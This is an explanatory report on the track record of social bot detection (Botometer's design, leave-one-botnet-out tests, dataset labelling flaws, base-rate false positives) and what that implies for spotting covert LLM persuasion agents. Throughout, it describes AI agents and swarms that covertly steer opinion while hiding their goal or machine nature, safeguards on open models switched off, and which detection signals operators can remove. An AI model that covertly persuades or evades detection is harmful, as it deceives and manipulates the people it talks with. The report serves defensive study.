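# What social bot detection's track record implies for detecting covert LLM persuasion agents

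## Social bots, persuasion agents and what a detector has to decide

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Researchers have studied these accounts since about 2010, and much of that work has tried to tell them from people. Someone who wants to shift opinion covertly can now use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to argue with strangers from an ordinary-looking account. Whether more than a decade of bot detection helps find such a system depends on what the older detectors measured, and they often measured something other than covert persuasion.

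*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a social bot by automation alone, regardless of purpose. This report uses that definition, which covers accounts with little else in common. A weather bot that posts tomorrow's forecast for one city every evening and names its programmer in its profile misleads nobody. A fake follower may never post anything; its owner sells it, along with a few thousand others, to a customer who wants to look popular. A political amplifier works with other accounts under the same control, reposting a party's messages within seconds to push a slogan up the list of trending topics.

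Many accounts are only partly automatic. Cresci and colleagues describe cyborgs, accounts that software runs until a person steps in to avoid detection, and their definition counts these as bots. If a tester labels a cyborg human because it can reply to a message, and a detector flags it as a bot, the tester will count that as an error, though the detector's builders would count it as a success.

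### What a language model adds

A covert LLM persuasion agent is a system driven by a large language model that tries to change people's views or actions while hiding its goal, and often hiding that it is a machine. It counts as an agent because other software lets the model read replies, post, and choose whom to answer, as well as produce text on request.

The political amplifier cannot answer a question. Some older bots generated their own text. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026), a survey that first appeared in 2023, mentions bots that used Markov chains, which choose each word according to how likely it is to follow the previous few. Such text tends to read well for a phrase and then become incoherent. An LLM agent can respond to what a nurse has just written about her ward. It can keep up a persona, such as a retired teacher with a grudge against the water company,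 by storing notes on what it has already claimed about itself. If an argument about cost doesn't persuade a particular reader, it can try an argument about fairness the next day.

Many such agents could also work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep their identities and memories over time. They pursue common objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adjust as they go to engagement, platform cues and people's replies. They need little human oversight, and they can operate on several platforms.

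Swarms differ from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. In its classic form, such behaviour relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, and investigators generally find it because the accounts act too much alike to be independent. The swarm is partly a projection, but its definition is still useful because it shows which of the old giveaways an operator might now remove.

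### Four questions that come apart

People who ask whether an account is "a bot" may want to know any of four things: whether it is automated, whether it deceives others about who runs it, whether it acts together with other accounts, and whether it pursues a persuasive goal that it does not disclose. For a political amplifier that poses as an ordinary citizen, the answer to all four is yes, which may be why people used one word for so long. For other accounts, the answer may be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

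| Case | Automated? | Deceives about who runs it? | Acts with others? | Undisclosed persuasive goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who polishes posts with a chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Paid human troll | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Declared campaign bot | Yes | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Lone agent in private chats | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |

Someone might write an angry post about parking fees and have a chatbot tidy the grammar. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, may well flag the post, and in a narrow sense it would be right. But the opinion is still that person's own, and they sign the post and publish it themselves.

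Paid trolls pose the opposite problem. An influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it, can run without any automation. Schroeder and colleagues describe the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency as human-driven, with staff posing as Americans. A perfect test for automation would clear every account operated by hand.

A declared campaign bot answers voters' questions under the candidate's name, and the campaign states in the profile that the account is automated and exists to win votes. An account classifier, a program that scores each account for how likely it is to be a bot, should flag it, but nobody has a reason to remove it for deception.

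The lone agent is hard to detect with nearly every existing method because it has no partner accounts to resemble and no public posts to collect. It also doesn't have to pose as a human. A chatbot that everybody knows is a chatbot can still steer its users toward a policy on somebody's behalf, in which case only its goal is in doubt.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most of the older research is about automation, and most of its results describe account classifiers, of which Botometer is the best known. Suppose someone runs a classifier on 100 accounts, 20 of them bots, and flags every account that scores above a chosen threshold.

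| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Humans | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all accounts examined that really are bots: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of the real bots that the classifier flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 15 of 23, or about 65%.
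- **False positive rate** is the share of human accounts that the classifier wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.

The false positive rate here is 10%, but barely two in three flags are correct. The 10% is the share of human accounts that get flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls as bots become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

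Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bots but usually flags more humans too. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bot above a random human, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The 20 bots and 80 humans, for example, form 1,600 bot-human pairs. If the bot has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.9.

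This arithmetic requires somebody to establish first which 20 accounts are the bots. Those labels, which everyone then treats as correct, are called the ground truth. Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody can draw a fair sample of all bots, because operators work hard to stay hidden and the known examples come from networks that somebody has already caught. It is therefore useful to run an out-of-sample test, which uses accounts from a source that supplied none of the training data.

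Labels for a hidden persuasive goal are even harder to get, because they would have to record what the operator wanted. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that without a confession, a leak or access to the agent's instructions.

### Who can see which evidence

Detectors use three kinds of signal (text, behaviour and links between accounts), and Ferrara finds all three among the earliest detection rules. Text signals include how much an account repeats itself and which keywords and sources it uses. Behaviour covers what the account does and when, and here it also includes the profile. Examples are posting rate, account age and the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Links between accounts include who follows whom and how similar the accounts are. An analyst can build a similarity network, a graph that joins accounts whose recorded actions are unusually alike.

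Members of the public and outside researchers can see public posts, their timestamps and any follower lists the platform displays. Researchers used to collect these in bulk, but X (formerly Twitter) ended free data access for researchers in 2023, Reddit restricted its own, and Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, the main tool for studying Facebook and Instagram from outside. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, though Cresci and colleagues find the resulting programmes much more limited than the earlier access. The restrictions barely affected bot operators, who can run accounts by hand or from virtual phones.

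The platform has all the data outsiders can see, plus the login records, network addresses, device details and registration data that can link two seemingly unrelated profiles to one office. It can usually read private messages too, unless encryption prevents it. Only the platform can carry out a takedown, the removal of a set of accounts that it attributes to one operation. It normally doesn't have the instruction that started an agent.

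The company that supplies the model holds that instruction, provided the operator uses the company's own service. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned over a covert campaign of Chinese origin against data centres in the United States. The operators hid who they were and what motivated them. A prompt that states a hidden goal is about the most direct evidence of that goal. The supplier sees much less of what happens after the text leaves its service, and it may see nothing at all when an operator downloads an open model and runs it privately.

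In the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had already built agents on freely downloadable Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off.

### How persuasive, and how common

LLMs persuade well in experiments with paid participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, a chat raised support by about 20 percentage points over a placebo, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, since the videos lasted a minute at most and the typical chat had seven turns.

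*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of models and people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. They did this by writing more and replying faster, averaging 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached disappeared. A covert agent has good reason to write short, slow replies to pass for a person, so it may lose this advantage. It would still argue about as well as one of the coached debaters, and its operator could run many copies. The effects also faded. Among participants the team surveyed again, typically ten months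 later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

Those experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation is under way. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tests a hidden goal on its own. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and, for some of them, instructed it to argue quietly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive chat. The instructed chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never saw it come up. Users in that group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did.

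It is uncertain how far this carries over to social media. An assistant must wait for its user to mention money or work, whereas an agent on a platform can go where people are already arguing, as researchers showed when they ran undisclosed LLM accounts on a Reddit debating forum. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) grants that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

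Nobody knows how many covert LLM persuasion agents are active, and the figures in circulation measure other things. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate by Ng and Carley that bots produce roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events, but that estimate includes every kind of automated account, such as news feeds. The true number of ordinary bots is also unknown, as the court dispute between Elon Musk and Twitter's management showed.

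The evidence so far is a collection of cases. Frenkel and colleagues reported campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and spread false posts with minimal human involvement, and they called the campaigns crude. A month later, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working at scale. The October paper describes four levels of increasing autonomy: people who use a model to write posts, synthetic personas under human direction, agents that adapt with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. The two findings are compatible because agents can open accounts and post without reaching the highest level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of humans and models to come first.

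Model suppliers also publish cases, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its examples are the most notable the company had found, not typical misuse, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is. All these cases are also a biased sample, because they include only what somebody noticed. An agent that writes privately to one person at a time, using a model on its operator's own machine, is the kind least likely to be counted.

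## How account classifiers worked and why they failed on unfamiliar bots

For years Twitter gave researchers cheap access to its data, so they did most of their work on automated accounts there, much of it with a single tool called Botometer. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media opened this account classifier to the public in May 2014, originally under the name BotOrNot. Visitors entered a username and received a score for how automated the account looked. The score did not measure whether the account had a persuasive goal.

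### From a username to a score

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes the early version of Botometer. The program first fetched an account's public profile, its 200 most recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets by others that mentioned it. Because Twitter limited how much data a program could request, Botometer did not work through full follower lists. It took its information about an account's contacts from the people the account retweeted or mentioned, and from those who retweeted or mentioned it.

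The program then turned this material into 1,150 numbers, which researchers call features. Some came straight from the profile, such as the account's age in days and the number of digits in its username. Others described the popularity of its contacts, the shape of the retweet network, the timing of posts, and the grammar, length and emotional tone of the tweets. There were so many features because Botometer summarised many of these quantities in eight ways: minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and entropy. For example, if a script posts every ten minutes, day and night, the standard deviation of the gaps between its tweets is close to zero. A person with the same average gap posts in bursts and stops to sleep, so the standard deviation is far larger.

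A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, turned the features into a score. Each tree is a branching series of yes/no questions. The first question might be whether the account is more than 300 days old and, if it is, the next might be whether more than half of its posts are retweets. Each path ends in a verdict of "bot" or "human", whichever label was more common among the training accounts that followed it. The training algorithm chooses the questions by trying many features and cut-offs and keeping the ones that best separate the labelled bots from the humans.

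A single tree tends to fit the quirks of the accounts it was built from. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each from a different random sample of accounts and with only some of the features available at each question. Botometer grew 100 trees, so if 83 of them classified an account as a bot, its raw score was 0.83.

Many users wrongly took that to mean an 83% chance that the account was a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* how they tried to address this confusion in version 3, launched in May 2018. They first calibrated the score with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to the share of training accounts at each score that were bots. The curve spreads out the crowded middle of the range but doesn't change how accounts rank, so the AUC stays the same.

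Calibration of this kind is only right for a population like the training data, and roughly half of the training accounts were bots. Version 3 therefore also reported a "Complete Automation Probability", which brings in the base rate through Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / P(S)

Here S is the account's score and P(bot) is the base rate. If a score is twelve times as common among bots as among humans, 92% of the accounts with that score will be bots in a collection that is half bots. At the 15% base rate Botometer assumed, the figure is 68%. That 15% was the upper end of an estimate of 9–15% that Varol and colleagues had made by running their classifier on millions of Twitter accounts, so the correction depended on the output of the tool it was meant to correct.

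The high reported AUCs all came from tests on accounts from the same collections as the training accounts. In 2017, Varol and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 using five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the labelled accounts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth and rotated until each part had served as the test. Yang and colleagues reported 0.97 for version 3, and version 4 reached 0.99 in 2020. When Varol and colleagues tested their 2017 classifier on newer accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand, the AUC fell to 0.85. Training on both collections together raised it to 0.94.

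Researchers still used Botometer widely. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, reported over half a billion queries in total. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed the service's logs from September 2020 to June 2023 and counted 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts. About 97.5% of these queries came from bulk users, mainly researchers and developers checking long lists of accounts. Social scientists often ran a bot detector before studying topics such as elections or vaccines, either to remove bots from their data or to compare bots with people, so any error in the detector also affected their findings.

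### Where the labels came from

The random forest can learn only the distinction in its labels. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer acknowledge that the field has no agreed working definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers cannot tell whether some accounts are bots. They used the available labels, which came from many different sources, as a stand-in for ground truth.

Botometer's only training set until 2016 came from honeypots. In work published in 2011, Lee and colleagues had set up accounts that posted meaningless messages and collected their followers, on the theory that only bots would follow such accounts. Later sets included fake followers that researchers had bought from vendors and accounts from a public list of self-declared bots. Another set contained 62 political bots, all run by one person. One set of human accounts consisted of celebrities.

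People labelled other sets by eye. To label the newer accounts in their 2017 test, Varol and colleagues drew 300 from each tenth of the classifier's score range and gave them to volunteers. The volunteers saw examples of bot and human accounts but received no precise instructions, and they spent a little over half a minute on each account. Two volunteers judging the same account agreed 75% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed with the classifier slightly more often, 79% of the time.

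The word "bot" therefore meant different things in different datasets. In yang-2013, a collection from 2013, it meant that an account had posted links from a public blacklist, which is evidence of harm. In a dataset of stock market discussions, it meant signs of coordination. The purchased followers were deceptive by design. Only some of the labels recorded automation itself, and none recorded a hidden persuasive goal. A classifier trained on all the datasets together learned a mix of harm, coordination, deception and automation, and a covert persuasion agent could show some of these without the others.

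Labels also went out of date. While building version 4, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues found 332 accounts labeled "human" that their new classifier scored as bots (*Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, 2020). They checked 50 by hand, and most of the labels no longer held because the accounts had been silent for years, now spread spam, or ran through third-party apps. Three quarters of the 332 came from the honeypot collection, which the team dropped from the final training data.

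### Leaving one botnet out

Cross-validation cannot show how well a classifier will detect a kind of bot that nobody has labelled. In *LOBO* (short for "leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) designed a test that comes closer. They gathered more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, including accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels, fake followers from sellers, job-offer spammers, and the accounts that had attacked two journalists in August 2017. To collect human accounts, they started from a real user and followed outgoing connections for up to four steps, assuming that real people seldom follow bots.

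They first trained classifiers in the usual way on 30 features, with about 105,000 bots and as many humans. The best classifier labeled 97.8% of unseen accounts correctly. Then they removed one class of bots from the training data, retrained, and tested on the removed class, repeating this for each class. Average accuracy fell to 54.9%. Because three huge botnets dominated the collection, they repeated the test with 500 bots from each of the larger classes, and the average was 57.5%.

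Echeverría and colleagues call the first average almost as bad as random guessing, but the comparison is loose. The test set holds only bots, so the figure is recall, and a program that labeled every account a bot would score 100%. The results for individual classes are more informative. In the balanced version, the classifier caught 98.1% of the "Bursty" botnet, whose members posted a few links right after opening their accounts and then went silent. It caught 0.71% of one class of social spambots, which imitate ordinary users, and 1.97% and 2.19% of two classes of plain spammers. Random guessing would have caught about half of each. By the classifier's measures, the bots in these three classes resembled the humans in its training data more than they resembled the other bots.

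Botometer was similarly uneven. When Echeverría and colleagues sent it samples from their collection, it scored 99.4% of that class of social spambots above 0.5, but only 2.75% of the Bursty bots. Botometer version 3 was trained on those social spambots but not on the Bursty bots, which may well explain the gap if that was the version they queried.

A few training examples were often enough to fix the problem. The classifier caught under 1% of the hard-to-spot social spambots when its training data included none of them, 72% when it included eight, and about 95% when it included 32. Detection of other classes hardly improved. For a collection of honeypot bots, 256 examples raised the share caught only from 80% to 84%, perhaps because such a collection mixes accounts from many operators. So a classifier can usually learn to detect the rest of a botnet once somebody has found part of it by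 other means. Finding that first part is harder, and an agent that works alone may have no second account to catch.

Version 4 of Botometer was designed to address this kind of failure. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues noticed that human accounts had much the same score distribution whichever dataset a classifier was trained on, but bots from an unfamiliar dataset received lower, more human-like scores. The features that distinguished bots from humans also varied by type of bot. Adjective use helped to identify traditional spambots, emotional tone distinguished social spambots, and fake followers followed far more accounts than followed them.

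The team therefore trained a separate random forest for each type of bot, using accounts of that type and an equal number of human accounts. The deployed version has six of these specialist forests, for fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf (political accounts faking grassroots support), financial bots and other bots. The team kept the older all-purpose forest to detect humans. To score an account, the program runs all the forests and uses the result of the most confident one. If the fake-follower forest gives 0.9, the other specialist forests give less than 0.3 and the all-purpose forest gives 0.4, which counts as 0.6 in favour of "human", then the program uses the fake-follower forest's result and the account gets a high bot score.

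On six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%. This was a real gain, but Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues point out that two of the six datasets contained bots that were also in the training data. When they pooled the test accounts into one large set, recall rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. They also warn that such results depend so heavily on the choice of datasets that a critic can easily find examples to make any method look bad. It must be just as easy to find examples that make a method look good.

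### A question about earthquakes

Version 4 was built on the idea that each collection represents a type of bot, so enough collections would cover most types. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this idea in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They took the public datasets on which researchers train and compare Twitter bot detectors, and tried to separate bots from humans with a single decision tree at most four questions deep. Such a simple tool should have failed if bots really were hard to tell from people.

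On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, a deep neural network that reads tweets had achieved essentially perfect results. A decision tree that checked only whether an account had used the word "earthquake" nearly matched the best published systems, with an accuracy of 0.98.

The explanation is how the dataset's creators found their human accounts. They reused accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which a program looked for people who tweeted about an earthquake and sent them a question about their situation. Anyone who answered in ordinary language was presumably a person. This was a sensible way to confirm that somebody was human, but it meant that all the humans in the dataset had written "earthquake" and hardly any of the bots had. A neural network with access to the text could score almost perfectly by using that difference, and readers could not have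 known this from its accuracy alone.

Other datasets had similar flaws. In twibot-2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave an accuracy of 0.82, against about 0.87 for the best published system. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users and followed their connections, which brought in many verified accounts, and they had automatically labelled every verified account human. Paid annotators judged the rest, and the creators discarded accounts on which the annotators disagreed too much. In the honeypot collection, two questions about each account gave an accuracy of 0.91, and much of that came from the date the account was opened. Lee and colleagues had gathered spam accounts over about eight months from December 2009. Such accounts seldom last long, so few of them had been opened more than a month before collection began.

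The shallow trees did clearly worse in a few cases. On rtbust-2019 they scored 0.71, about 22 points below the best system. However, the dataset's creators had identified bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets, and Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data. With it, a simple rule might have done well there too.

A simple rule that gets good results is useful if it also works on other datasets. To check this, Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots a classifier flags and the share of humans it clears. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the share of bots in the dataset.

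| Dataset held out | Balanced accuracy on the datasets used for training | Balanced accuracy on the held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 (honeypots) | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
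| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

On six of the ten datasets, the random forest was barely better than guessing. Most of the other four were not really unfamiliar. The two Cresci datasets contain the same batch of bought followers, and cresci-2017 also reused spam accounts from yang-2013. For midterm-2018, Hays and colleagues point to similar ways of collecting and labelling accounts. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had earlier found that cresci-2017 was easy for classifiers trained elsewhere, and attributed this to spambots, which appear in nearly every dataset.

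The design favours pessimistic results because the forest used only four counts (followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that include the account), which were available in nearly all the datasets. Botometer has over a thousand features and might work better on unfamiliar datasets. But Hays and colleagues found similar results when they compared datasets two at a time, using every feature the two shared. In some pairings, the classifier did clearly worse than guessing. This can happen when bots are very active and humans are quiet in one dataset, and the reverse is true in the other.

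Hays and colleagues also tested version 4's assumption that spammers are alike. If they were, it should be impossible to tell from a spammer's features which dataset it came from. But a decision tree with four questions identified the right dataset out of seven 97% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which gives small datasets equal weight, was 75%, compared with less than 15% for guessing. One question was enough to separate two batches of fake followers. A sub-classifier for spammers therefore learns about the particular spammers in its training data. Hays and colleagues conclude that adding many more datasets made in the same way would probably not help much.

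### What newer detectors achieve

Botometer's developers had already found that adding training data could make a classifier worse. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019) introduced BotometerLite, a faster model that uses only the information in an account's profile. The developers trained versions of it on every possible combination of eight datasets. The version that best balanced accuracy on accounts like those in its training data with accuracy on unfamiliar ones used five of the datasets, partly because some datasets contradicted others.

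Other researchers turned to graph neural networks, which use the links between accounts. Such a network represents each account as a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the numbers of linked accounts, so an account surrounded by bots ends up with numbers similar to theirs. One of these detectors, RGT, scored about 0.87 on twibot-2020, the result Hays and colleagues used for comparison. Its developers had trained it on accounts from the same dataset. Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained RGT on cresci-2015 instead and tested it on twibot-2020. Its accuracy was about 70% and varied by some nine points between training runs. BotRGCN, an earlier detector of the same family, reached 63%, which is quite close to the accuracy of labelling every account a bot, since about 56% of the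 accounts in twibot-2020 are bots.

Some recent detectors do better. *BotSSCL* (2024) adopted the leave-one-botnet-out test and reported that its method generalised to unseen bots on two datasets. Qiao and colleagues designed their system specifically to generalise. It first rewrites an account's profile as a short text. A large language model then summarises the account's past posts by theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. A smaller language model is trained on both texts to tell bots from humans.

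A second network is trained to predict which dataset each account came from, and the training procedure adjusts the main model so that those predictions fail. This penalises the main model for relying on features that identify the dataset, as the earthquake shortcut did. A further step moves bots from different datasets closer together in the model's internal representation, and does the same for humans.

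The new system was trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two collected later. Its accuracy was 79.8% on twibot-2020 and 96.4% on Fox-2023, which covers a botnet whose operators used a language model to write posts. On Fox-2023, its macro-F1 was 94%, compared with 23% for an ordinary random forest using profile data. (Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for bots and one for humans, that each combine precision and recall.) GPT-5.4-nano, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, classified only 48% of accounts correctly on twibot-2020 and 40% on Fox-2023.

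The result on Fox-2023 is the most hopeful in this literature for detecting LLM-driven accounts, because the system had never seen that botnet. But it covers only one botnet, and the summaries were useful because its bots posted in an unusually emotional and aggressive way. A persuasion agent instructed to sound calm would not show that pattern.

The 79.8% on twibot-2020 needs more caution. Asking only whether an account is verified scores 0.82 on that dataset. Two of the 13 training datasets consist entirely of celebrities or verified accounts labelled "human", and the system can see verification status in the profile text. It may have learned that verified accounts are human, the same rule that was used to label them in twibot-2020. The version of the system without any summaries of posts did just as well on that dataset, which is consistent with this explanation. Some of the apparent generalisation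 could therefore come from verified accounts being labelled human in both the training and test data.

### Labels, bots and data

Bad sampling is enough to explain many of these failures, even if bots did not become more sophisticated. The forest that scored 0.52 on gilani-2017 had trained on several datasets from the same few years, so bots had little time to evolve in between. Each dataset contained a narrow and unusual selection of bots and humans.

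Bots also changed. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves on Twitter. Until about 2011, most bots were crude accounts with few connections and repetitive posts. The second wave had more followers and more varied posts, and between 2011 and 2013 Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier to catch it. The classifier worked at first but failed on a third wave that spread from 2016. In an experiment, hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Twitter had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. Some of the change in bots was deliberate evasion, and some came from operators who mixed software with human work.

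The two causes are hard to separate because a newer dataset usually differs from an older one in both its labelling and its bots. In the 2017 test of Botometer, for example, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on accounts that were both newer and labelled differently. When Varol and colleagues trained and tested on the new accounts alone, they still reached only 0.89. This suggests more than half of the fall came from accounts that were harder to classify, or from noisier labels, and the rest from unfamiliarity. This division is rough because the new collection was also much smaller. The distinction matters because fresh labels would help with bots that have changed, but would do little good if researchers collected them as carelessly as before.

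The third cause was dependence on Twitter, not a flaw in the classifiers. Botometer needed Twitter's data every time it scored an account, and Twitter could change the terms. It had done so before on a small scale. In version 3, Yang and colleagues had added features to catch information operations, such as a mismatch between an account that claimed to be on US Eastern time and followers who were mostly on Moscow time. Twitter then stopped supplying time zones and language settings, and Botometer lost 49 of its 1,209 features. Suspensions also shrank the test data, and only one account was left in one class of spambots by the time Echeverría and colleagues went to download it.

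Botometer could no longer fetch data once free access for researchers ended in 2023. Elmas's logs show the public website going from about 520 checks a day in June to none by early July. The service came back in 2024 as Botometer X, which looks up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *botometer*, the notes OSoMe publishes with its software. The scores come from BotometerLite, so they are based only on profile information and ignore what accounts posted. If an owner has since sold an account or handed it over to a language model, Botometer X still gives the old score. It has no scores for accounts opened after the cut-off.

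The loss affects more than Botometer. The most recent test data in the 2026 work by Qiao and colleagues comes from the 2023 botnet. Without newer data from the platform, outside researchers cannot easily check whether a detector that works on those accounts would also find the agents that operators run now.

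## False positives when bots are rare

Even a detector that worked as well on unfamiliar accounts as on familiar ones could flag more people than bots, because people outnumber bots. The human share of flagged accounts depends on the base rate, and it is calculated the same way whether the detector looks for automation, deception, coordination or a hidden goal. However, nearly all the field tests are of detectors that look for automation.

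### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. In any collection of accounts, a share r × b are bots that the detector flags, and a share f × (1 − b) are humans that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The calculation again uses Bayes' theorem, but with a flag instead of a score. The table shows the results for 100,000 accounts and a detector that catches 90% of bots.

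| Bots among the 100,000 | False positive rate | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (15%) | 5% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 500 (0.5%) | 0.1% | 450 | about 100 | 82% |
| 10 (0.01%) | 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The first two rows describe the same detector. It flags 90% of bots and 5% of humans, so it is 18 times as likely to flag a bot as a human. Most of its flags are correct when there are about six humans for every bot, but most are wrong when there are 199. Even if it caught every bot, its precision in the second row would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, as in the third row, makes most of the flags correct.

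Nobody knows the base rate for covert LLM persuasion agents, so a detector's precision can't be calculated in advance. But for an assumed base rate, it is possible to calculate the false positive rate a detector would need. If one account in 10,000 is an agent and the detector catches 90% of them, its false positive rate must be no higher than about 9 in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct, and about 1 in 100,000 for nine in ten to be correct.

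It would be hard to show that any detector is that good. If a detector flags none of n confirmed humans, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 humans with none flagged, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. An agent mislabelled as human would count as a false positive when the detector caught it, so the labels would also have to be nearly perfect, and those from Botometer's volunteers were far from it.

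Investigators can ease the requirement in two ways. The first is to raise the base rate before running the detector. If they have a pool of suspicious accounts in which 15% are agents, the detector with a 5% false positive rate is useful. The second is to check each flagged account again. A second test with the same error rates would raise the precision in the second row from 8% to about 62%, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Two classifiers that both treat new accounts with few followers as suspicious will tend to flag the same innocent people.

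### Botometer at a realistic base rate

Researchers have done this calculation for *Botometer* with measured error rates. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) deliberately chose accounts that a person could identify as human or bot at a glance. The humans were members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots included 27 that posted in German and 928 from sources such as Botwiki, a public catalogue of creative bots, many of which state in their profiles that they are bots. The researchers also used accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. The collection came to 4,134 usable accounts, and a script requested new scores for it every day for three months in spring 2019.

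The AUC for the whole collection was 0.85. To estimate performance in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots and applied a strict threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study. Of the accounts Botometer flagged, 41% belonged to people (precision 0.59), and it missed 80% of the bots (recall 0.2). These figures imply a false positive rate of only about 2.5%, but with the same error rates and 0.5% bots, precision would have been about 4%.

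The results were worse for German accounts. When the test set combined German politicians with the Botwiki-type bots, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.1. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.93 when the humans were members of Congress. The bots were the same in both comparisons, so the gap must come from the politicians' scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser treat this mainly as a language problem, but most of the politicians whom Botometer wrongly flagged had been inactive during the test, so inactivity may have mattered as much as language.

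Scores were also unstable. Among the Botwiki-type bots, 27.2% had at least one daily score above 0.76 and at least one below it. The same was true of 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the members of Congress. A researcher who collected scores on a single day could have gotten a noticeably different list of bots by collecting them a week later.

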